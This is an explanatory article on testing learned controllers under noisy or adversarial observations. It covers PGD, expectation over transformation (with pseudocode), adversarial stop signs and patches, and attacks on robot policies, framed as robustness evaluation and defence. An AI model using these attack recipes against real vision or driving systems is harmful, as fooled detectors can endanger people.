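# Robustness testing of learned controllers with random or noisy observations

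## Learned controllers, random observations and what a robustness test asks

A learned controller is a trained program that repeatedly turns sensor readings into actions until a task ends. Such programs play video games, move robot arms and steer experimental cars. Robustness testing measures how often they fail when the readings are wrong, whether because of ordinary sensor noise, a camera knocked out of position, or deliberate tampering. Because the noise is random, the same controller can fail at a task in one trial and succeed in the next. The test result is therefore a probability of failure, which depends on assumptions about the noise and about how much of it an attacker can see.

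### The control loop

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a car that steers by GPS past a wall. The car has a true position (the state), and the receiver gives a reading of that position (the observation), which may be off by a metre. The controller, often called a policy, maps the reading to an action, here a steering angle. The action moves the car to a new true position, the receiver gives a new reading, and the loop repeats. Each step earns a reward, for example for progress towards the destination, and the rewards over a whole drive (an episode) add up to the return. Most definitions of the return multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor slightly below 1.

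At time t, the world is in state s_t, and the controller receives an observation o_t and picks an action a_t according to π(· | o_t). The probability of moving to s_{t+1} depends on s_t and a_t, so o_t affects the next state only through the action. A car with a bad reading can steer perfectly for a position it does not occupy. In the formal model of Zhang and colleagues, an adversary may swap the observation for a neighbouring one from a given set, but the true state stays the same. They also tested controllers without an adversary on simulated robot tasks, over 100 episodes that differed only by small random changes at the start. Controllers with high median returns occasionally had very low returns in individual episodes.

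A learned controller gets its mapping from observations to actions through training rather than from an engineer's formula. In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training shifts it towards those that raised the return. The deep Q-network (DQN), a common design for games, learns a function Q(s, a) that estimates the return after action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Imitation learning trains the controller on recordings of people doing the task. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe its simplest form as regression from observations to actions. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and output robot movements. The six such models that Sawada and Kasahara (2026) compared in *Beyond Single-Axis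 Testing* range from 0.68 million to 7.54 billion parameters.

### Where the randomness comes from

Sensor noise is the most familiar source of randomness in observations, and it adds a new random error to each reading. Its effect on performance varies a good deal between controllers. Much of the current evidence comes from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, and LIBERO-Plus, a harder version with seven kinds of disturbance. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that sensor noise on LIBERO-Plus reduced the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT by 20.4 percentage points, π0 by 14.8, and the paper's own model, w²VLA, by half a point. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which tests nine vision-language-action models on robots with hardware faults, also includes noise in the robot's readings of its own joints. In that test, training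 on disturbed images did not help against faults that left the images unchanged.

Viewpoint and lighting also vary, but more slowly than pixel noise. A camera that is knocked out of position stays that way for the rest of the day. A thousand frames from one tilted camera therefore contain a thousand draws of pixel noise but only one draw of viewpoint, and treating them as a thousand independent tests of viewpoint leads to far too much confidence. In *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), modest changes to factors such as the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting pose cut success from 95% to below 30%. w²VLA, which had tolerated sensor noise, dropped to 9.8% when the camera moved. Changes in lighting often do less harm. In Sawada and Kasahara's most severe conditions, the model UniVLA succeeded in 3.8% of trials with a displaced camera and 88.8% with altered light.

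Testing disturbances one at a time can miss failures that occur when they are combined. Sawada and Kasahara ran each of 400 set-ups under six disturbances separately (camera, lighting, starting pose, sensor corruption, imprecise movement and reworded instructions), then under all six together, keeping each disturbance's values the same. At the mildest severity, VLA-JEPA failed in 13.0% of the combined trials. In three quarters of those failures, it had succeeded in the same set-up under each disturbance alone.

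Some designers add noise on purpose. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add Gaussian noise to each observation before it reaches the controller, because knowing the noise distribution lets them prove limits on what an attacker can achieve. Unlike the other sources of noise, such as the light in a warehouse, this one has a distribution that the designer knows exactly and can sample as often as the computer allows.

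The last source of randomness is inside the controller. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, divides vision-based controllers into those that compute one action deterministically and generative ones that start from random noise. The diffusion policy of Chi and colleagues draws a sequence of future actions from a Gaussian distribution and refines it in a fixed number of steps, adding a little fresh noise at each. In their example, a robot must push a T-shaped block and can go round it on the left or the right. Both are good responses to the same observation, and the random draw selects between them. The robot carries out part of the planned sequence, then observes and plans again.

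A tester therefore can't assume that the same observation will always produce the same outcome. Three of Sawada and Kasahara's six models sample their actions, and for each of these they repeated all 8,400 disturbed trials with a new random seed. The share of set-ups that survived each disturbance alone but failed under all six together changed by at most 2.25 percentage points. The smaller net figures were less stable. In the first run of π0.5 at middle severity, success under the combined disturbances was 7 points below the share of set-ups that survived all six singly. In the second run it was 3 points below, so a comparison that depends on a difference of a few points needs more than one seed.

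### Acting on one draw or on many

Controllers with added noise come in two designs. Kumar and colleagues' controller takes one draw and acts on it:

a_t = π(o_t + δ_t), with δ_t drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the next time step brings a new draw. The other design makes many noisy copies of the same observation, evaluates all of them and only then acts. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, average the Q-values over m draws and take the action with the highest average:

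a_t = the action a that maximises (1/m) Σ Q(o_t + δ_i, a).

Variants replace the average with a statistic less sensitive to outliers. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) takes the most common best action across the noisy copies in games with a few discrete moves, and the median action where actions are continuous. All these versions require m network evaluations per time step, compared with one for the one-draw design.

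As m grows, an averaging controller becomes almost a deterministic function of the observation, so an attacker who knows the noise distribution can largely predict what it will do. A one-draw controller, by contrast, stays random until it acts. Kumar and colleagues attacked their own controllers, which act on a single draw, using a method that optimised over the mean of 128 noise draws. An attack could make the wrong action look best on average and still fail on the draw the controller used. Returns under attack stayed well above the proved minimum, and the researchers could not tell whether that minimum was too low or the attack too weak.

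Averaging can remove the noise that the designer added, since the designer can draw it again, but not an error that the GPS receiver has already made, because that error is the same in every noisy copy of the reading.

### Attackers, budgets and access

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) sorts published attacks by whether they interfere with a controller's observations, its actions or the physics around it. The attacks of interest here change observations. They need a limit, called the perturbation budget, because the test would be pointless if an attacker could replace the camera image with any picture. Xiao and colleagues use the maximum norm, under which no single pixel or reading may change by more than ε. Wu and colleagues limit the Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squares of all the changes) at each time step.

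Kumar and colleagues instead give the attacker one Euclidean budget B for the whole episode, to divide among time steps freely. In the game Pong, it makes sense to save it for when the ball is near the paddle. Per-step and per-episode budgets can't be compared directly. Perturbations of size 0.05 at each of 100 time steps have a combined size of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5 over the episode, so a guarantee for B = 0.05 over an episode is much weaker than one for 0.05 at every step.

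Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and look at outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but says the main reason to study them is that they test a system against the worst case. Neither term specifies what the attacker knows about the noise. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) describes one common assumption, that the attacker knows what type of randomness a defence uses but not the numbers it draws.

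The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the true observation o with a perturbation d of zero and repeats one update:

d ← Π(d + η ∇L(o + d)).

L is a score that rises as the controller's output gets worse, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the perturbation, and η is the step size. If a step takes d outside the budget, the projection Π brings it back, which for a Euclidean budget means shrinking d to the maximum allowed length. Kumar and colleagues adapt this method to attacks that last a whole episode. Their version considers only actions that would lower the estimated return by more than a preset amount, stops as soon as the controller switches to one of them, and saves the unused budget for later in the episode.

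This form of PGD ignores the noise that the controller will add afterwards, which can make the attack much weaker. Sun and colleagues attacked a vote-taking controller that scored 34.0 in the game Freeway when undisturbed. Ordinary PGD lowered the score to 32.0, while a version that accounted for the noise lowered it to 6.6 with the same budget.

Changing a controller's actions does not necessarily make it fail its task. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, construct a small grid world in which the path to the worst outcome passes through a square where the best move is also the most harmful one. An attacker who pushes the controller off its best move at every square therefore steers it away from the worst outcome. This is the reason for closed-loop tests, in which the controller's actions determine what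 it observes next and the score is the outcome of the task. In Sawada and Kasahara's trials, a run succeeds if the simulator registers the goal within a limit of 220 to 520 control steps, depending on the task. Task success can also be measured under attack. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), a vision-language-action model under six different attacks completed between 0% and 10% of its episodes, depending on the attack and the group of tasks. With a detector that intervened during the attack, it completed between 42% and 75%.

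### Who moves first

Once a test contains both noise and an attacker, somebody has to decide which comes first. Write n for the random draw and d for the attacker's perturbation, limited to the budget. A test may then report any of these failure rates:

- with no attacker, the probability over n that the controller fails when d = 0;
- with an attacker who commits before the draw, the highest failure probability over n that any single d can produce;
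- with an attacker who sees the draw, the probability over n that at least one permitted d causes a failure.

The rates never decrease from the top of this list to the bottom, because an attacker who commits early can choose d = 0 and one who sees the draw can ignore it. A small calculation shows that the gap between the rates can be large.

Suppose the GPS car drives down a passage with one metre of clearance on each side, and an error in the reading puts it off centre by the size of that error. The attacker can shift the reading by d, where |d| ≤ 0.8 metres, and the receiver's own error n is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 metres. The car hits a wall if |d + n| > 1. Dividing any threshold for n by 0.5 gives the matching threshold for a standard normal variable Z.

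| Condition | The car hits a wall when | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, no noise | never, since 0.8 < 1 | 0% |
| Noise, no attack | n is above 1 or below −1 (Z beyond ±2) | 2 × 0.02275 = 4.6% |
| Attacker commits first, d = 0.8 | n is above 0.2 or below −1.8 (Z above 0.4 or below −3.6) | 0.34458 + 0.00016 = 34.5% |
| Attacker sees the noise | n is above 0.2 or below −0.2 (Z beyond ±0.4) | 2 × 0.34458 = 68.9% |

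The committed attacker does best at the edge of the budget, because shifting further right adds more crashes on that side than it prevents on the left. Choosing d = −0.8 would work equally well. But the attacker must choose a side, and about half the time the noise pushes the other way. An attacker who sees n first can choose the side that matches and causes a crash whenever the noise exceeds 0.2 metres in either direction, which almost exactly doubles the crash rate. The attack alone causes no crashes, so a tester who measured the attack and the noise separately and added the results would have reported only the 4.6% caused by noise.

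If the designer had added the noise and the controller could average 25 draws of it, the standard deviation would shrink to 0.5/√25 = 0.1. The committed attacker would then succeed 2.3% of the time, and the attacker who sees all the draws would succeed 4.6% of the time. The controller can't average receiver noise this way unless the car carries more receivers or waits for more readings.

Whether an attacker realistically acts before or after the noise is drawn depends on where they intervene. Someone who sticks a pattern on a road sign does so before any car approaches, and cannot know the angle, the light or the pixel noise. Someone who alters the signal between the receiver and the controller sees the noisy reading, and can infer the error if they can also see the car's true position. A single test may contain both orders. In Kumar and colleagues' set-up, the attacker chooses each perturbation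 after seeing the current observation, including its sensor noise, and everything earlier in the episode, including past noise draws. The controller then adds its new noise. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) has the attacker and defender submit their changes simultaneously. For the attacker, this amounts to committing first, since neither side can react to the other's draw.

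Three approaches to testing address these quantities. Expectation over transformation (EOT) searches for the committed attacker's best move, the one perturbation that does the most harm on average over the random changes. Randomised smoothing adds noise of a known distribution and proves a limit on the harm that any attacker within the budget can do. Sampling leaves the attacker out, draws disturbances from a model of ordinary operation and estimates how often the controller fails. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists this as a separate task from finding some failure or finding the most likely one. The approaches differ on whether noise protects a controller or only weakens the attacks used to test it, whether wrong actions along the way count as a failed task, and how useful the results are when the conditions of actual use differ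 from those of the test or have an unknown distribution.

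## The case for attacking the average over random transformations

An ordinary PGD attack computes the gradient of the loss at one exact input, which the controller may never receive when observations are random. The camera tilts, the light changes or the designer's noise generator adds a disturbance, so the input differs each time. Advocates of expectation over transformation (EOT) argue that an attack which ignores this variation optimises the wrong function, so its failure is little evidence that the controller is robust.

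Suppose an image reaches the controller either correctly aligned or shifted by one pixel, with equal probability, and an attacker can add one of two patterns to it. A fine checkerboard raises the controller's error score by 1.0 when the image is aligned and lowers it by 1.0 when it is shifted, because the shift swaps the light and dark squares. Broad stripes raise the score by 0.6 when the image is aligned and 0.5 when it is shifted. PGD on the aligned image selects the checkerboard, whose average effect is zero. An attack on the average selects the stripes, which raise the score by 0.55 on average. A tester who ran only PGD on the aligned image would mistake the attack's poor choice of pattern for protection by the random shift.

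Tests that ignore randomness also give designers an incentive to add more of it, because doing so can improve a controller's score whether or not it removes the harmful inputs. In the Freeway test described earlier, ordinary PGD missed most of the damage that an attack accounting for the noise could do. This argument assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the random changes but must choose an attack before they are drawn.

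### The dispute over stop signs

EOT came out of an argument about self-driving cars. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) perturbed 100 photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a detector (a program that finds and labels objects in an image). They then printed the results and photographed the prints from two distances. Among the examples from their iterative attack (a close relative of PGD) that worked on the computer, 32% stopped working at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres. Because a car sees a sign from many distances as it approaches, they argued that a majority vote over video frames would recover the right label.

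When Lu and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign classifier with a cruder one-step method, the share of examples that stopped working fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% at 1.5 metres, which did not fit their other results. They attributed this to the method's coarser patterns, which a camera can still make out from further away. Each perturbation therefore worked best at a certain range, rather than simply weakening with distance, and the attacks in the experiment did not try to widen that range. They asked whether anyone could build examples that worked from most viewpoints.

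Athalye (2017) answered the following week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website. The post first confirmed the weakness by showing that a classifier took a perturbed picture of a cat for a desktop computer, but recognised the cat again after a zoom of 1.002. Athalye then optimised the perturbation over many random rescalings instead of one fixed view, and the new image fooled the classifier at all the scales he had chosen. The same procedure worked with random rotations, shifts and noise.

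Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) named the method and extended it to solid objects in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. For each input, they picked a wrong label at random and tried to make the image classifier Inception v3 report it. Their flat images had to produce the chosen label despite rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, rescaling by 0.9 to 1.4, and changes in position, brightness and pixel noise. Their simulated objects had to produce it from any angle. Finally, they 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball in colour, with "rifle" and "espresso" as the target labels, and took 100 photographs of each.

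| Test | Correct before the attack | Correct after the attack | Given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, 1,000 random transformations each | 70.0% | 0.9% | 96.4% |
| 200 simulated objects, 100 random poses each | 68.8% | 1.1% | 83.4% |
| Printed turtle, 100 photographs | 100% | 2% | 82% |
| Printed baseball, 100 photographs | 100% | 10% | 59% |

Even without an attack, the classifier mislabelled about 30% of the inputs in the first two tests (its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs is 78%), so a simple count of errors would have overstated the attack's success. The last column avoids this problem by counting only inputs that received the attacker's label, which happened to unaltered inputs just 0.01% of the time. The physical evidence is more limited because it covers only two objects. The photographers also chose their viewpoints by walking around the objects,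 so the percentages don't estimate a failure rate over any defined distribution.

Robustness to more viewpoints also required larger perturbations. The average change per pixel was about 100 times larger for the simulated objects than for the flat images. For some distributions of transformations, no perturbation works. For example, a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value erases any change the attacker made.

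Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) did not concede at once. In a second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they acknowledged the cat images but pointed out that a classifier receives an already cropped image. A detector has to find the sign first, and it places its bounding box slightly differently each time, which adds another random shift that the attack must work under. They ran two standard detectors on another group's altered stop signs, and both detected the signs about as well as real ones.

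By December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had fooled object detectors by minimising the mean stop-sign score over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching a sign (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). All three of their patterns worked when inserted digitally into new videos. When printed, only the most extreme pattern worked reliably, and they suspected that poor contrast with a tree behind it had helped.

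The clearest evidence against the majority-vote argument comes from a drive-by test in *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018). Chen and colleagues used EOT to design three altered stop signs for the detector Faster R-CNN, set each beside a real one in a parking lot, and drove towards them with a phone filming from the windscreen. The detector recognised the real sign in every frame but the altered signs in only 1 of 405 frames, 0 of 445 and 0 of 367, so no vote over frames would have helped. The attack depended on white-box access to that detector, and six of seven other detectors found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs of one of the altered signs. No car acted on any of these detections, so the test does not show whether wrong outputs would lead to a failed task.

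### The objective and its gradient

Let x be the original input, x' the attacker's version, and t a random transformation drawn from the distribution T. The system receives t(x'). Athalye and colleagues choose x' to

maximise E_{t~T}[L(t(x'))], subject to E_{t~T}[D(t(x'), t(x))] < ε.

E_{t~T} is the average over draws of t, L is the score that the attacker wants to raise, and D measures the difference between two inputs. The constraint applies to the camera image after the transformation. For the turtle, x is the colour pattern wrapped around the shell and t(x) is a picture of the turtle from one angle. D compares the pictures because only they matter to an onlooker.

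In practice they replaced the constraint with a penalty and maximised the average of L(t(x')) − λD(t(x'), t(x)), where a larger λ keeps the altered input closer to the original. Most tests of controllers use a simple norm budget, and PGD's projection step keeps the altered input within it.

Their L is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's label. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so raising this objective raises a lower bound on the label's average probability. The objective also penalizes attacks that work unevenly across draws, because a draw that gives the label a probability of 0.001 contributes −6.9, compared with −0.7 for a probability of 0.5.

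Where to take the average depends on how the controller uses its random draws. If the controller acts on one noisy draw, the tester averages the score over draws, as above. If the controller averages its outputs over many draws before acting, the tester should apply L to that averaged output, because the controller acts only on that average.

To climb this objective, an attack needs the gradient of an average, and under mild conditions this equals the average of the gradients:

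∇E_{t~T}[L(t(x'))] = E_{t~T}[∇L(t(x'))].

If T contains a finite number of transformations, this is the rule that the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. With a continuous range of angles or noise values, the derivative is a limit, and taking that limit before averaging needs justification. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) discusses the conditions for a closely related gradient. The main one is that the rates of change stay below some function with a finite average, so that rare draws can't dominate. A standard network with a smooth loss and bounded images normally satisfies this. The formula also requires that T not depend on x', which holds as long as the attacker's choice doesn't affect the random draw.

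The GPS car from the previous section shows how the exchange can fail. If the attacker scores 1 when the car hits a wall and 0 when it doesn't, then for almost every value of the receiver's error n, a tiny change in the attacker's shift d doesn't change the score. The gradient is therefore zero on almost every draw, and the average gradient is zero too. Yet the crash probability rises from 4.6% to 34.5% as d goes from 0 to 0.8 metres, and is still rising by about 0.7 percentage points per centimetre at 0.8. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) requires the score to change continuously with the optimised variable for every draw, and a score that jumps from 0 to 1 breaks this condition. A tester can avoid the problem by optimising a smooth score, such as the squared distance from the middle of the lane, and counting crashes only at the end.

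### Sampling the gradient

Nobody can average over every possible angle and noise value, so the attack draws K transformations and uses the mean of their gradients:

g_K = (1/K) Σ ∇L(t_k(x')), with t_1, …, t_K drawn independently from T.

This estimate is correct on average for any K, but its error shrinks slowly as K grows. If one component of the gradient has standard deviation s from draw to draw, the mean of K draws has a standard error of s/√K. Going from 5 samples to 20 therefore halves the error but quadruples the computation, because each draw needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. An attack with 40 steps and 20 samples per step takes 800 such passes for one image.

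The full loop is short:

```
given: input x, score L, distribution T, budget ε,
       step size η, N steps, K samples per step

d ← small random perturbation within the budget
repeat N times:
    g ← 0
    repeat K times:
        draw a new t from T
        g ← g + (1/K) ∇_d L(t(x + d))
    d ← Π(d + η g)          # Π returns d to the budget ε

draw M new transformations from T
report the share of them on which the system fails for t(x + d)
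```

The random start matters in cases like the GPS car, where small shifts to the left and right of d = 0 are equally harmful. The crash probability is therefore flat at d = 0, and even an exact gradient gives no direction. The new draws at the end matter more, because a perturbation can overfit to the transformations used to create it, and only new draws reveal this.

The K required depends partly on the number of steps. Mohamed and colleagues note that optimisation converges with gradient estimates that are correct on average. With small steps, the errors of successive estimates partly cancel, so in principle even K = 1 can work if the attack runs for long enough. But many PGD variants keep only the sign of each gradient component, and that sign is nearly random when the sampling error is much larger than the true value. When the number of steps is fixed, more samples per step usually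 make the attack stronger.

Sampling a transformation can take a lot of computation. For 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues used 40 rendered views per step but reused up to 80% of them from the previous step, so they rendered as few as 8 new ones.

### Transformations without a usable gradient

Some systems process an observation in ways that have no helpful derivative. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a rounded number stays constant under most small changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, deal with this by backward-pass approximation. The attack runs the real processing step q forwards and computes the loss from its actual output. On the way back, it uses the derivative of a similar but smooth function. If q returns something close to its input, as compression does, the simplest substitute is the identity function,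 whose derivative is 1:

∇L(q(x')) ≈ ∇L(z), evaluated at z = q(x').

The substitution belongs only in the backward pass. When the real step was also replaced in the forward pass, the attack became much weaker or failed outright. Each approximate gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. If the processing is also random, the tester applies the approximation to each draw and averages the resulting gradients as before.

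A poor gradient approximation can make a defence look stronger than it is. The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), for example, applies several randomly chosen image operations in random order. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), choosing k of n operations gives n!/(n−k)! possible sequences, so choosing five of ten gives 30,240. The original evaluation of BaRT relied on backward-pass approximation. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), attacks using this approximation were far weaker than the same attacks with better gradients, even on a version of BaRT that used only differentiable operations. One bad approximation in a chain of operations may spoil the whole gradient.

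If the tester can't see inside the system at all, repeated queries can take the place of gradients. The attack adds its own Gaussian noise σu to the input, records the score, and gives more weight to the noise directions that scored well:

g ≈ (1/K) Σ L(t_k(x' + σu_k)) u_k / σ.

Each u_k is a new draw of standard Gaussian noise, and each query uses a new transformation t_k, which the system may draw itself. This is an instance of the score-function estimator that Mohamed and colleagues describe. It estimates the gradient of a slightly blurred version of the objective and uses only the values of L, so it works even for the crash score of 0 or 1. Subtracting a constant, such as the mean score so far, from every L can reduce the variance without biasing the estimate.

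This requires many queries, because the variance tends to grow with the number of random values, and a 299 by 299 pixel colour image has 268,203 of them. A black-box attack that fails after a few thousand queries is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

### What happened to randomised defences

EOT became a standard part of testing after Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences for image classifiers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted for 2018. Seven of the nine depended on gradient masking, meaning that attacks failed for want of useful gradients although harmful inputs existed. They broke six completely and one partly, under the conditions that each defence's own authors had set. EOT was central to the attacks on three of them:

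| Defence | Random element | Accuracy under the original attacks | Accuracy under EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Rescales each image and pads its edges | 32.8% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Drops pixels, or rebuilds the image from patches of others | over 60% | 0% |
| Dhillon and colleagues | Switches off some of the network's neurons | one-step attack only | 0% |

The attack on Guo and colleagues' defence also needed backward-pass approximation. Dhillon and colleagues had taken a single gradient step, based on one random draw. Averaging over 10 draws at every step reduced accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031 (with pixel values from 0 to 1).

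Xie and colleagues considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible" because there were too many random patterns to cover. Their defence enlarges an image to one of 32 sizes and places it at random inside a frame of 331 by 331 pixels, which gives 12,528 combinations. But sampling error depends on K and on how much the gradients vary between draws, not on the total number of combinations, just as a pollster doesn't need a larger sample for a larger country. The attack they did run fitted the perturbation to a small fixed set of patterns.

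Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got the same 0% accuracy for this defence even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten on the same altered image. A perturbation that worked on 90% of draws would pass that test only 35% of the time.

These were image classifiers from 2018, and the results are best read as a correction of their evaluations. They don't prove that noise can never protect a model, and EOT can fail to find harmful inputs that exist. The demand for adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after seeing the complete defence, has lasted. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also listed warning signs of gradient masking that a tester can easily check, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, an attack without gradients beating one with them, or accuracy staying above zero when the perturbation size is unlimited.

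### How many samples are enough

An experiment from 2025 measured what happens when K is too small. DRIFT, a defence by Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, before an ordinary classifier sees it. They trained the filters so that their gradients point in different directions, which makes the average harder to estimate from a few draws. On one classifier, ViT-B/16, they repeated the same PGD attack with 5, 10 and 20 samples per step and recorded accuracy:

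| Budget (maximum change per pixel value) | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At the two larger budgets, accuracy fell by 19 percentage points between K = 5 and K = 20, with about a third of that drop after K = 10. Accuracy was still falling at K = 20, so 38.6% at a budget of 4/255 is an upper limit on the defence's robustness to this kind of attack. Guesmi and Shafique's main adaptive tests, which combined EOT with backward-pass approximation, used K = 5 and gave 64.2% for the same classifier and budget. Without the approximation, which the smooth filters don't need, the figure was 56.7%. A tester who relied on the 64.2% figure alone would overestimate accuracy under attack by at least 25 points.

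With so few filters, sampling may be the wrong method. If all four are equally likely, five random draws miss at least one of them 77% of the time, and ten draws miss at least one 22% of the time. An attacker who has the filters could run each one once per step and get the exact average gradient with the same computation as K = 4. Sampling becomes necessary when the distribution is continuous or very large, and it is then useful to report accuracy at increasing values of K until accuracy stops falling.

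### Patches

So far the attacker has altered one known input. Someone who puts a sticker on a wall doesn't know what else will be in the picture, so the sticker has to work in many scenes. The objective gains a second source of randomness:

maximise over p: E_{x~X, t~T}[L(A(p, x, t))].

Here p is the patch, x is a scene drawn from a collection X, t sets the patch's position, size and angle, and A pastes the patch into the scene. Athalye and colleagues mention that Brown and colleagues used EOT to make such a patch. The loop stays the same, except that each sample now includes a scene as well as a placement. A patch is usually visible, so a limit on its area or shape replaces the pixel budget.

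Chen and colleagues used this form for their stop signs, with the whole sign as the patch and a collection of background images as X. They changed only the red area so that people could still read the sign. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then discards most of them. The discarding step has no gradient, so Chen and colleagues ran it normally, treated the surviving regions as fixed, and differentiated only the part of the network that labels them.

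Their indoor results also show the effect of a gap in T. The adversarial signs mostly worked from the front or at moderate angles, but at 60 degrees the detector recognised all three as stop signs. Chen and colleagues explain that they had not simulated the distortion caused by oblique views. EOT provides no guarantee outside the distribution the tester chose, which is a serious problem if deployment differs from the test.

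### Controllers

A controller adds two more things to average over. It meets many states in the course of an episode, and it may draw random numbers of its own, as a diffusion policy does when it generates a movement. For one perturbation d that stays in place throughout, the tester can

maximise over d: E_{s, t, ξ}[L(π(t(o(s) + d), ξ))].

In this formula, s is a state, o(s) is the observation in that state, and ξ is the controller's own random draw. L might measure how far the action is from the right one. If the tester records states from ordinary runs, the only change needed to the loop above is that each sample consists of a recorded state, a transformation and a value of ξ.

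But recorded states come from runs without an attack. Once d pushes a robot arm off course, the arm reaches positions that may be absent from the recordings. The distribution of states then depends on d, and the simple exchange of gradient and average no longer gives the whole gradient. The objective that matches the tester's real interest is the return R over a complete episode τ:

minimise over d: E_{τ~p(τ; d)}[R(τ)].

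For controllers that choose actions with known probabilities, there is an exact formula. Mohamed and colleagues describe the equivalent for training, where the variable is the controller's parameters. Put d in their place and the gradient becomes

∇_d E[R(τ)] = E[R(τ) Σ_i ∇_d log π(a_i | t_i(o_i + d))],

where the sum runs over the time steps i. The probability of an episode is a product of the controller's action probabilities and the probabilities with which the world moves from one state to the next. The perturbation changes only what the controller sees, so the terms for the world have no gradient with respect to d and drop out. The tester therefore doesn't need a differentiable simulator. A deterministic controller has no such probabilities, and for a diffusion policy they are hard to compute. In those cases the query method from earlier still applies, with a whole episode as one query.

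The random transformations also have to be redrawn as often as the real disturbance changes, with new pixel noise at every step but only one camera angle per episode. Redrawing the angle at every step would let errors in opposite directions cancel, making the test easier than the real problem.

Optimising d over whole episodes takes a lot of computation. With 20 episodes per update, 300 control steps per episode and 40 updates, one attack calls the controller 240,000 times, and the estimate may still be noisy because each return depends on hundreds of actions. A compromise that needs less computation is to optimise d on recorded states and then run complete episodes with the finished perturbation. The resulting failure rate fairly measures that perturbation's effect on the task, although a search over whole episodes might have found a more damaging one.

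## The case for adding noise on purpose and proving a bound

A failed attack may mean only that the search was too weak, as the randomised image classifiers of 2018 showed. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where adaptive attacks followed the early defences, and proposed certificates to end this cycle. A certificate is a proved lower bound on performance under every perturbation within a budget, including perturbations that no attack has found.

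Randomised smoothing produces certificates without analysing the network's inner workings. The designer only has to measure how well the network performs with the added noise. An attacker can only shift the distribution of this noise, so the distribution's shape limits how far performance can fall. Kumar and colleagues chose the method for controllers because it needs no strong assumptions about the network and works on large inputs such as images.

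### The proof for a single decision

The method began with classifiers. A smoothed classifier g applies an ordinary classifier f to noisy copies of an input x and returns the most likely answer:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ξ) = c), with ξ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) summarises the central result, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. If one class is sufficiently more likely than the rest under the noise, g gives the same answer for every input within a certain Euclidean distance of x. This distance is the certified radius, and Sun and colleagues give it as

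R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most likely class and the runner-up. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The formula comes from treating the noisy copies of x as a round cloud of points. An attacker who changes x by d moves the whole cloud by d. The old and new clouds overlap, so a network that is right on nearly all of the old cloud must also be right on part of the new one. In the worst case, all its mistakes lie where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, that region is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to d. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on statistical tests, shows that no other arrangement of the mistakes is worse. So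 if the right answer has probability p before the shift, it has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) after a shift of length B.

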